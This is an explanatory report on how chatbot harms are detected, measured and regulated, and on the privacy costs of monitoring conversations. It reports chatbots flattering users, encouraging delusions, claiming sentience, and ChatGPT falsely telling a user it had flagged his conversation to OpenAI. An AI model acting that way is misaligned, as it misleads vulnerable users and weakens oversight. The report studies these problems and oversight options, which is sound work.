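| Provider | Stored conversations from all users | Harms it isn't looking for, and what happens after the user closes the app |
| Regulator | Complaints, and whatever it orders companies to hand over | Problems that nobody reports and no company has measured |
| Court | Detailed evidence in a few cases | Everyone who doesn't sue |
| Law firm | Accounts from many possible clients | Injuries too small to pay for a lawsuit |
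| Journalist | Whole conversations that users or families share | Undramatic harm, and how common the problem is |
| Support group | Similar stories from its members | People who don't realise that anything went wrong |
| Clinician | The injury, sometimes in several patients | The chatbot, unless somebody mentions it |
| Incident database | Reports from many places | Whatever never reached the news |
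| Outside researcher | Donated conversations and the results of tests | How typical either of them is |

### What providers look for

In March 2025 Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes these emails as one of the first signs that something was wrong. OpenAI already had the conversations, but its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, and not yet for self-harm or psychological distress.

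The statistics that OpenAI did collect were misleading. In April it tested several new versions of ChatGPT's default model on some of its users. These users preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone objected that HH flattered people too much, but OpenAI released it on 25 April.

Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's HH update within hours and complained so loudly that the company decided to withdraw it that weekend. The chatbot had told one user that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Flattery of that kind is easy to spot and fun to post, and everyone had received the update at the same time. Someone convinced by a chatbot that he has made a great discovery is less likely to post the conversation as a joke. The March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, as Altman more or less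 admitted, and it stayed in use.

OpenAI now searches conversations for signs of suicide and self-harm, but it has acknowledged that its classifier, the program that rates content, sometimes underestimates how serious a message is. In a later post, OpenAI said it had also worked on detecting warning signs that emerge only across several conversations. People still have to review some of what the software finds, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the reviewers as a tiny group that cannot keep up.

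Complaints could fill some of the gaps, but users have to know something is wrong before they complain. The people who emailed Altman in March were mostly delighted. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged, until another chatbot, Gemini, helped him out of it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later read the whole conversation and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). A user who believes that has little reason to complain to the company.

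The companion chatbot users interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* mostly dealt with bad experiences on their own, for example by limiting their use. They also faced stigma for having an AI companion, which makes it embarrassing to complain about one. A provider that counts complaints may therefore underestimate the harm from products that people are ashamed of using.

### OpenAI's figures

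OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some people belong to more than one group, so adding these numbers would count them more than once.

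To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review the definitions, and searched real ChatGPT conversations for matches. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations for psychosis and emotional attachment after GPT-5's release in August 2025.

OpenAI warns that small differences in method can change the results a lot, because such conversations are so rare. Suppose 0.10% of users show signs of suicidal planning and the detection system finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags one in 2,000 other users. The company would then report 0.15%, which is 1.5 times the true figure. The system could also miss real cases, which would lower the estimate. OpenAI didn't publish its error rates, so outsiders can't correct for either kind of error.

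The 0.15% also measures how many users are in danger, not how many ChatGPT has harmed. Someone who writes about a plan to die counts the same whether ChatGPT's answer is excellent or terrible. OpenAI reported that its latest model met the company's standards in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. For real conversations on these subjects, it gave only a relative figure, an estimated 65% reduction in the rate of responses that didn't fully meet its standards. That could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many substandard responses as the second.

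OpenAI's more recent publications cover use more than harm. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes how often people use ChatGPT, for what tasks and in which regions, based on aggregated data. In October 2026 the company published its first report on teenagers. They spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

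Although the average is reassuring, a safety report should also show how the heaviest users are doing, because even 1% of a million teenagers is 10,000 people. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the problems, since unhappy people may use chatbots more.

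OpenAI also reported that teenagers paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters. Without a comparison group that got no reminder, nobody can tell how many would have paused or stopped anyway.

Anthropic has published figures about Claude, but they measure different things from OpenAI's. In June 2025 it reported that 2.9% of conversations were about emotional support, advice on personal matters or companionship. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used AI to rate about 1.5 million conversations. In roughly one in 1,300, it found a severe risk that Claude was distorting the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. Nobody can rank the two companies from these numbers, because Anthropic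 counted conversations and OpenAI's main figures count people per week. Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had released no figure comparable to OpenAI's 0.15% by May 2026, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### From one percentage to millions of conversations

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's percentage to estimate how many conversations Americans have with chatbots each year in which they seek support with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. They also estimated how many times a year the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source gave either number, so they built both estimates from partial data.

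They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered 140 million in January 2024, 300 million a year later and about 850 million in December 2025. They assumed steady growth between those dates. To include other chatbots, they scaled the total up using ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI services, which was between about 75% and 60%. About 18% of ChatGPT's users are American. Applying that share to all chatbots gave 34 million weekly users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

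Next, they assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week. That is about 51,000 conversations a week at the start of the period and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals are roughly 4 million for 2024 and 12 million for 2025.

Based on OpenAI's tests of the successive models behind ChatGPT, they assumed that 60% of responses were poor until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October onwards.

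| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Poor responses | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Poor responses per conversation | 0.60 | 0.33 |

The rate of poor responses fell by almost half, but their number rose by about two-thirds because there were three times as many conversations. A company that said its chatbot had become much safer and a campaigner who said more people were getting dangerous answers could both be telling the truth. The researchers call this "mitigating", meaning that each conversation is less risky but more people are exposed.

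They also tested how firm that label is by running a simulation in which the numbers of poor responses could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the numbers of conversations by a factor of 1.5. The label was "Mitigating" in 59% of runs. In 32%, the trend was too unclear to classify, and in 10%, the rate of poor responses was going up. Both factors are rough guesses.

This calculation depends almost entirely on OpenAI, which published the 0.15% figure once, in October 2025. The calculation applies that figure to all 24 months and to every chatbot, so the tripling comes entirely from growth in users. It would not show whether people had become more or less likely to confide suicidal thoughts to a chatbot. Character.AI, which had 45 million monthly users in 2025, is popular with teenagers and designed to agree with them, so its figures may be quite different from ChatGPT's.

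The share of poor responses is a bigger problem because it comes from tests that OpenAI made deliberately difficult by choosing conversations likely to make the model fail. OpenAI says the error rates in these tests are "not representative of average production traffic". If 6% of responses in ordinary conversations were poor in 2024 instead of 60%, the total for that year would be 240,000 rather than 2.4 million. OpenAI's standard is also stricter than the researchers' question, since a response can fall short of what the company wants without encouraging users or failing to discourage them.

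Other errors make the yearly totals of poor responses too low. The 0.15% covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out people who ask for help with vaguer thoughts. It also counts a user only once a week, even if they have five conversations with explicit signs. But these omissions probably don't offset the effect of the difficult tests, so the totals are still likely to be too high. The fall in the rate is more believable because OpenAI separately measured an improvement in real conversations, although that evidence also comes from the company itself.

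### What reaches the incident databases

Mengesha and colleagues compared their estimates with two public databases of harm from AI, which draw mainly on the news. Volunteers submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. The database had 1,460 incidents when the researchers looked. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to sort news stories. It had collected 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

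After duplicates and general articles were removed, the OECD's monitor had one relevant American suicide in 2024 and three relevant cases in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two suicides in 2024 and six cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2025. These counts and the millions in the estimate measure different things. News outlets usually report a case only when there is a death or a lawsuit, and most poor responses presumably lead to neither. Still, nobody could tell from so few cases whether chatbots were becoming safer.

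The researchers' software put the harm recorded in the AI Incident Database for 2025 at between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, which looks closer to the estimate. Almost all of that came from two entries, one covering OpenAI's statement about its suicidal users and the other an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. Because the total is partly based on OpenAI's own statement, it is not a fully independent check on OpenAI's figures.

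An incident appears in such a database only if somebody detects the harm, recognises that AI was involved, keeps a record and tells someone else about it. Whoever runs the database then has to find the report and decide that it fits. Doctors could see the bleeding in the 40 people who took ibuprofen, but in most of those cases nobody would recognise that AI was involved. The harm to the accountant in the bakery example would go undetected, because he had no idea that the chatbot had lost him a client.

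What gets into the databases also depends on who contributes. Of the 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, who mostly sent in articles they happened to read. Both databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic harm to English speakers than slow or scattered harm.

The OECD's monitor can also count one event more than once. It groups articles published within four days of each other, so a story about a lawsuit over a death can look like a new incident if it appears weeks after the death. Some entries involve no injured person. For instance, the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026) describes a feature that OpenAI had planned and then delayed.

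### How Clio finds patterns

Providers can use *aggregate monitoring* to find patterns across many conversations without reporting on individual users, so they don't have to wait for news coverage. Anthropic described its system for this, Clio, in December 2024.

A language model first writes a short summary of each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. A conversation about ibuprofen might become "the user asks whether a painkiller is safe with another medicine". Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. It uses these numbers to sort the summaries into groups, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different users, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.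 Anthropic's staff can then browse the groups, starting with broad subjects and moving to narrower ones.

Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects it already knew, and Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy. Clio has also found patterns that nobody could have seen in one conversation, such as a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation in that network looked like a violation of Anthropic's rules.

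Clio would easily group the 3,000 conversations containing the ibuprofen error under drug interactions. But that group would look harmless, because a summary of what people asked doesn't show that the answer was wrong. Somebody would have to check the answers too. If the company gave that job to the model that made the mistake, the model might well approve its own answer. A pharmacist reading 50 of the conversations would be more reliable, and so would software that compared the answers with a medical reference.

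Discarding small groups protects users, since a group of three people with a rare disease could reveal who they are. It would also hide the harm to the accountant. If six people received the false story about his conviction, their conversations would either be discarded or end up in a much larger group about choosing an accountant.

Sorting by conversation can also miss harm that builds up across one person's chats. A lonely man may talk to a chatbot about work on Monday, his divorce on Tuesday and his neighbours on Wednesday, and grow more dependent on it each week. Clio could put those conversations in three different groups. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Engagement-Optimized Care* that most safety checks look for an acute crisis in a single exchange and miss harm that develops over weeks. They followed 18 Americans who used chatbots for emotional support, most of whom had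 started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations. One couldn't remember how the shift began, and noticed it only after wondering why a conversation was so upsetting. To find this kind of harm, a provider would have to follow the same user over time, which is much more intrusive than counting conversation topics.

Outsiders also depend on what the provider chooses to publish. Anthropic has released several studies that use Clio or similar methods, some with unflattering findings, but it decides which questions to study.

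### People who hear from users

Clinicians are often the first to see an injury, but even those who know the patient well may not learn about the chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but didn't tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

A psychiatrist can sometimes recognise a pattern among patients who talk about their chatbot use. Keith Sakata, of the University of California, San Francisco, wrote in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who needed hospital treatment after losing touch with reality because of AI. In Denmark, researchers searched the records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. The true number is probably higher, because the notes mention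 a chatbot only if someone brought it up. Still, this is one of the few counts that doesn't come from a chatbot provider or the news.

Journalists can collect cases from many places and read whole conversations if users or families agree. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. This was enough to show that the problem was real and that the stories were similar, with ChatGPT repeatedly telling people that they had made a discovery or could reach another dimension. The cases couldn't show how common such crises were. OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is more than 10,000 times larger than the newspaper's count, but it includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT.

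Support groups bring together people who thought they were alone. Etienne Brisson of Quebec founded the Human Line Project after a relative's crisis in 2025, and it gathers accounts from users and their families. A member who reads that ChatGPT also called a stranger's theory revolutionary may realise that the praise meant nothing. But people join only after they suspect that the chatbot misled them, so such a group would never have heard from the baker.

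Law firms can compare the stories of people who ask them for help. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law filed seven suits against OpenAI on the same day. Courts can then use discovery to get much better evidence than a journalist can. But they see only the cases somebody thought worth bringing, and a settlement can end a case before the evidence becomes public. The 20 million ChatGPT logs in the copyright litigation could reveal a great deal about wrong medical answers, but the news organisations' lawyers are searching them for newspaper articles and can't freely use the rest.

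### Donated conversations

Researchers without access to a company's logs can ask users to share their own. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. About 15% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking, and the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in more than a fifth of their messages.

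Only a complete log can show this kind of gradual development, and outsiders can check the researchers' definitions against real text. But all 19 people took part because something had gone wrong, so the study can't show how often chatbots claim to be sentient in ordinary use, or how many people hear the claim and dismiss it. A few users with very long conversations can also dominate the totals.

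WildChat, a broader collection published in 2024, has a different bias. Researchers gathered about a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their conversations recorded. Someone who knows that researchers are recording the conversation will probably ask about an embarrassing illness elsewhere. Vecchione and colleagues let participants decide whether to share transcripts, which is fair to the participants but may leave out the worst conversations.

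A donated log of the ibuprofen conversation would be useful only if someone noticed the error in it. With a million conversations, researchers could search for every question about blood thinners and check the answers. They might find a few dozen and learn that the mistake was common. Unlike incident databases, this method wouldn't depend on users knowing that the chatbot had misinformed them.

### Tests with invented users

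Researchers can also pose as users, which lets them send the same messages many times without exposing anyone's private life. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers on 18 August 2026. The institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, used the same prompts and kinds of accounts both times to see what the new mode had changed.

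After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the supposed teenager to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should. The testers also linked more than a dozen new accounts to parents' accounts and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, but no parent received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts where testers had discussed such subjects for weeks.

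OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect how its protections work. The link between a parent's account and a teenager's can take several hours to become fully active, and a spokesperson said that most of the tests might have been over by then. Common Sense Media answered that it had kept some accounts linked for long enough and still got no timely alert, according to 凤凰网.

The institute seems to have the stronger argument if some accounts were active for long enough, but outsiders can verify little. The testers can't see whether the system failed to detect their messages, detected them and decided against an alert, or was still switching on. OpenAI could answer this from its records. It could also publish how many alerts it sends to real parents and how often its reviewers find that it should have sent one. The institute takes money from the AI industry, including from makers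 of products it evaluates, though it says it keeps full editorial control.

Tests with invented users are good at exposing faults that anyone can trigger. If a tester asks about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner 200 times and gets a wrong answer 60 times, the company has a problem, whoever the real users are. But the tester has to think of the question first, and the test can't show how many people ask it or whether they believe the answer. A tester posing as a teenager may also write about suicide more directly than a real teenager would, which makes the chatbot's task easier than it is in practice.

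### What regulators can demand

A regulator can get information from a provider that journalists and researchers can't. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they test and monitor companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from users' attention, and what they do with personal information from conversations.

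Asking seven companies the same questions could reveal that several have the same problem. But the FTC can't publish trade secrets, and its studies can be slow. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Companies may also have little to report about harms they have never measured. If the FTC had asked OpenAI about delusions early in 2025, the company would have had no results from searching conversations for them. The FTC would get more comparable answers if it ordered every company to examine a random sample of conversations, using the same definitions, than if it asked for existing documents.

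The FTC also receives complaints directly. *Wired* magazine obtained 200 that mentioned ChatGPT, filed between November 2022 and August 2025. Most were about ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription, but a few described delusions or other psychological crises. That is too few complaints to reveal much about a product with hundreds of millions of users.

In the European Union, researchers may be able to get data through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe. The regulator can then order a company to provide data for research into serious risks to society, including risks to physical and mental health. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

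Article 40 covers chatbots only in part. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The law defines a platform as a service that spreads its users' content to the public, which an ordinary chatbot conversation doesn't do. A chatbot that searches the web may count as a search engine. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025. But if the Commission designated only the search feature, OpenAI could argue that the law didn't cover a conversation about suicide in which ChatGPT didn't search the web.

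Regulators and researchers can more easily examine a chatbot that is built into a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. A researcher could therefore have a right to data about Grok's answers on X but not about the same answers given in a separate app.

Even where Article 40 applies, a company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The same article gives researchers an easier route to quick access to data that is already public, but that route is almost useless for studying private chats.

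### Could chats have a public archive?

Targeted advertising once raised a similar problem. A political campaign could show one message to young women in Ohio and a different one to retired men in Florida, and neither group would know what the other had seen. Facebook opened a searchable archive of political ads in 2018. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act now requires the largest platforms and search engines to publish every ad they show, along with who paid for it, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. Each ad must stay in the archive for a year after it last appears.

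An ad archive like this lets anyone find misleading ads that were targeted at other people. This works because ads have a fixed text, advertisers want people to read them, and they contain nothing written by the people who saw them. A chatbot's answer has none of these features. If a woman asks about her blood thinner, the reply may repeat her age, diagnosis and doctor's name, and those details would remain even if her question were removed. Even if the answers were anonymous, readers would still need the questions to understand many of them.

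Advertising archives have had trouble even with the simpler task. *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (Le Pochat et al., 2022) found that Facebook was wrong 83% of the time when it had to judge ads that advertisers hadn't declared as political. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because of faults in its ad archive and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data.

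Some parts of a chatbot service would suit an archive, such as the ads that appear beside or inside a conversation. Providers could also publish the instructions they give to every copy of the chatbot, with the date of each change. An independent body could ask each major chatbot the same few thousand questions every day, from new accounts, and publish all the answers. If the questions covered common drug combinations, the tests might reveal the ibuprofen error within a day, but they wouldn't show what a chatbot tells someone after three months of conversation.

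For private conversations, statistics are more realistic than an archive. In an essay written for the Knight First Amendment Institute while the EU AI Act was still a draft, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed that AI companies publish regular transparency reports, as social media companies do. A company would explain how it defines and detects each kind of harmful answer, how often each kind occurred, and how well its safeguards worked. It would need to examine only a small sample of conversations. Software could pick out those about medicine or living people, and experts would then check whether the answers were correct.

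OpenAI's October 2025 figures come close to this for suicide, psychosis and emotional attachment, but they omit the detection system's error rates. They also don't cover wrong medical answers or false statements about people, which are harder to measure because someone has to find out what is true. That objection is weaker now than when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, because current models can do much of the checking against published sources.

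A sample would give a good estimate of how often a chatbot invents criminal convictions, but it would almost certainly miss the accountant's case. If six conversations out of a billion contain the false story about him, a random sample of a million has about a 0.6% chance of including any of them. The provider could search all its conversations for his name, but only if somebody gave it a reason to. It also shouldn't put the results in a public archive, because far more people would then see the false conviction than the six who had already read it.

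## What does monitoring conversations cost in privacy?

Monitoring reduces privacy even when it works, because software has to examine everyone's conversations to find the dangerous ones, and people then read many that turn out to be harmless. How much privacy is lost depends on how rare the danger is and how the provider responds to a flag. A provider can prevent most of this loss by making conversations unreadable even to itself, but then it can't search them for evidence or patterns.

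### What providers monitor now

A typical provider runs classifiers that rate users' messages and the chatbot's answers for signs of danger. A high rating can make the chatbot refuse a request or show a crisis line, or it can send the conversation to a human reviewer. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, suspend the account or pass the case to colleagues who decide whether to call the police.

Christakis compared what the providers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek told users in February 2026. All five providers can have people read conversations, but only Gemini's chat window warned users not to type anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. A provider can also keep a flagged conversation long after the user deletes it, as Anthropic's policy allowed.

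All five providers promised not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers those promises genuine. But the companies share data with contractors for purposes such as safety auditing, and users usually can't find out which contractors may read their chats. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that the policies of six American companies often omitted essential information. OpenAI spread its rules on chat data over at least six documents. Four of the six companies appeared to train their models on children's chats.

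Companies also process conversations for reasons other than safety. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and if a user has memory switched on, the company can by default use past chats to choose which ads to show. With at least two of the five chatbots that Christakis studied, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down lets the company train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Someone might welcome software that looks for suicide risk but object to all other uses of their conversations, so Christakis recommends separate settings for safety, analytics and training.

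### What outside companies receive

Some data goes to companies that have no part in safety monitoring. In *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues opened accounts with 20 popular chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded what the browser sent out. Seventeen shared data with at least one outside company.

Most of them did not send out the conversation itself. Fifteen sent the conversation's web address or identification number, which lets an advertising or analytics company link several pieces of data to the same chat. Claude's website sent the user's name and email address to Intercom, a customer support company, along with a page title that contained a keyword from the question.

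Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn went further by sending the full question and readable parts of the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a service that records users' screens to show website owners how people use their sites. Clarity also received the user's name and email address. Each company's privacy policy names some outside recipients but leaves out Clarity.

Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no outside companies. This is more reassuring for Duck.ai, which doesn't track its users, than for Gemini and Meta AI, whose owners, Google and Meta, run their own advertising businesses.

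Seven of the 20 chatbots had a private mode, and in those sessions the researchers found no conversation text or user identity going to outsiders. They counted 13 pairings of a chatbot with an outside web domain, against 178 in normal chats. This comparison overstates the benefit of private modes, because the 178 pairings come from all 20 chatbots and the researchers started recording private sessions later in the visit. They also ran only one short session per mode, in one browser. None of the three chatbots that sent text to Clarity had a private mode.

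With a private mode of this kind, the provider still receives the text and can run its safety checks. The loss of privacy to trackers is therefore the easiest to prevent. Genspark, for example, could hide conversations from Clarity without making it harder to detect a suicidal user.

### How many harmless users does a detector flag?

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, of whom 900 are planning serious violence. A detector catches 90% of those 900 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 810 people and wrongly flag about 900,000, who are called *false positives*. Only about one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning violence.

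If engineers cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the detector would still flag about 9,000 harmless users, and one flag in 12 would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the detector could flag no more than about one in 1.1 million harmless users.

A far larger share of the same detector's flags would be correct if it looked for a more common danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be 1.35 million people on this service.

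| | Real cases found | Harmless users flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence, 0.1% false positive rate | 810 | About 900,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Planned violence, 0.001% false positive rate | 810 | About 9,000 | 1 in 12 |
| Suicidal planning, 0.1% false positive rate | About 1.2 million | About 900,000 | More than half |

Wrongly flagging someone as suicidal can also do less damage, since showing a crisis line does very little harm to someone who doesn't need it, while a police visit can do a great deal.

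These error rates are invented. Christakis found that the real error rates for decisions to involve the police are almost entirely hidden from the public, as are the criteria and the number of cases. A published rate would also need careful reading, because errors add up across messages. If a detector wrongly flags 0.001% of messages and its mistakes are independent, a harmless user who sends 100 messages has about a 0.1% chance of being flagged at least once. Among 900 million such users, about 900,000 would again be wrongly flagged.

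### What human review can and cannot repair

Reviewers can clear many false positives by reading the context. For example, the context might show that a message about poisoning a business partner refers to a fictional character.

Even if reviewers in the first example correctly dismissed 99% of the 900,000 false flags and upheld 90% of the real ones, about 9,000 harmless users and 729 dangerous ones would remain flagged, or about 12 harmless users for each dangerous one. At ten minutes per case, the review would take about 150,000 hours, or a week of full-time work for about 3,750 people. An AI model could check the flagged conversations first so that many are never read by a person, but it might make the same mistakes as the detector.

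Reviewers can't find the 90 people the detector missed, and in this example they wrongly dismiss another 81. They also see only the text. A man who writes that he is going to kill his brother may be furious, joking or serious, and the facts that would settle the question, such as whether he has bought a gun, may not be in the conversation.

Even when a reviewer clears a user, a stranger has still read the conversation. Christakis recommends telling users, where feasible, when a provider escalates their chat for review. This would let harmless users object, but it could also warn someone who is planning an attack.

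### Who is hurt by mistaken flags?

In 2022 the New York Times reported on a San Francisco father who had photographed his sick toddler's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, and he lost years of emails and photographs. A chatbot provider could make the same kind of mistake when monitoring conversations.

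Monitoring poses the greatest risk to people who write about violence for good reasons. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder are horrified by unwanted thoughts of harming someone they love, and their descriptions of those thoughts can sound like threats. A woman with a violent husband may ask how badly she could hurt him in self-defence. If the provider suspends her account, she may lose the only place where she felt able to ask.

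Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues studied collections of tweets used to train hate speech detectors and found that tweets in African American English were up to twice as likely as other tweets to be labeled "offensive". That research is old and did not concern plans for violence, but it is a good reason for providers to publish separate error rates for different languages and dialects.

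### Do people confide less when they think someone is watching?

Some people probably reveal less to a chatbot when they think someone may read the conversation, though little of the evidence comes from present-day chatbots. In a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, people answered personal questions from a character on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled the character were less afraid of revealing things about themselves than those who believed a person did. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles about terrorism had dropped after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in June 2013. State surveillance may frighten people more than a company's safety checks do.

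The digital rights group EFF predicts that without privacy protections, people would hold back from asking chatbots how to get abortion pills or escape an abusive relationship. This is plausible, but the survey of privacy norms found that many people confide in ChatGPT even though they consider such conversations sensitive.

Users' openness with chatbots may depend partly on a misunderstanding. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support at least once a month. Participants mistakenly believed that the rules protecting what people tell a licensed therapist, such as the health privacy law HIPAA, also covered their chats. The study can't show how many people stay away because of privacy fears, since the researchers interviewed only people who still used chatbots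 this way.

Monitoring may discourage people from asking some questions, and a provider can't count how many go unasked. If suicidal users learn that certain words lead to a human review or a police visit, some will avoid those words, and the chatbot will have no reason to offer them help.

### The case for monitoring

The person in danger may be someone other than the user, who has no say in the user's privacy settings. TechSpot, citing a police affidavit, reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI to a man in Florida who had told ChatGPT several times that he planned to hurt his former girlfriend. Local officers identified her and learned that he had been sending her anonymous messages since the break-up. The case suggests that monitoring can find a real threat, but it doesn't show how many harmless conversations people at OpenAI read for each case like this.

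Users can benefit from monitoring too. Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, so only the provider's systems could have recognised the danger. Monitoring can also find mistakes that no user recognises, such as the wrong answer about ibuprofen and blood thinners. A system like Clio, which monitors conversations in aggregate, finds such mistakes while people read much less of what users write.

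Monitoring may also reduce privacy only slightly if the provider already stores the conversations, trains on them and uses them to choose advertisements. Banning the safety classifier would leave the conversations on the same servers. There is therefore good reason to cut other uses of the data before safety monitoring, though this is a poor argument for keeping data the company no longer needs.

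Monitoring and privacy don't always conflict. King (2025) asked Congress to limit the personal data used in AI training, and to make companies report safety metrics and give vetted researchers more access. The case for monitoring is strongest when software responds within the conversation or counts a problem across many users. It is weakest when a provider has people investigate individual users for a very rare danger, because most of the users they investigate will be harmless.

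### Chats the provider cannot read

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to its chatbot, Meta AI, in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta promises in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* that "no one — not even Meta" can read the conversations.

Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, explain how this works. The user's phone connects through a relay run by another company, which knows who the user is but can't read the message. Meta's servers receive the message without the sender's identity. Before sending anything, the phone checks a cryptographic certificate showing that the server is running the software Meta has publicly logged. It then encrypts the message so that only a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the server's hardware, can decrypt it. The language model writes its answer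 there, the system encrypts it for the phone, and the hardware wipes the data from its memory.

The protection is weaker than ordinary end-to-end encryption between two people, because it depends on the chips, the software and the relay. The security firm Trail of Bits found 28 problems in the underlying system, and Meta fixed the eight serious ones before launch. Another firm, NCC Group, warned that Meta could identify users if it colluded with the relay. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* reports that a third firm, Secorizon, examined 40 sections of the public logs that outsiders would use to check Meta's software and found that none had moved past its starting state. This raises doubts about whether outsiders could verify Meta's promise at the time, though it doesn't show that Meta could read anyone's chats.

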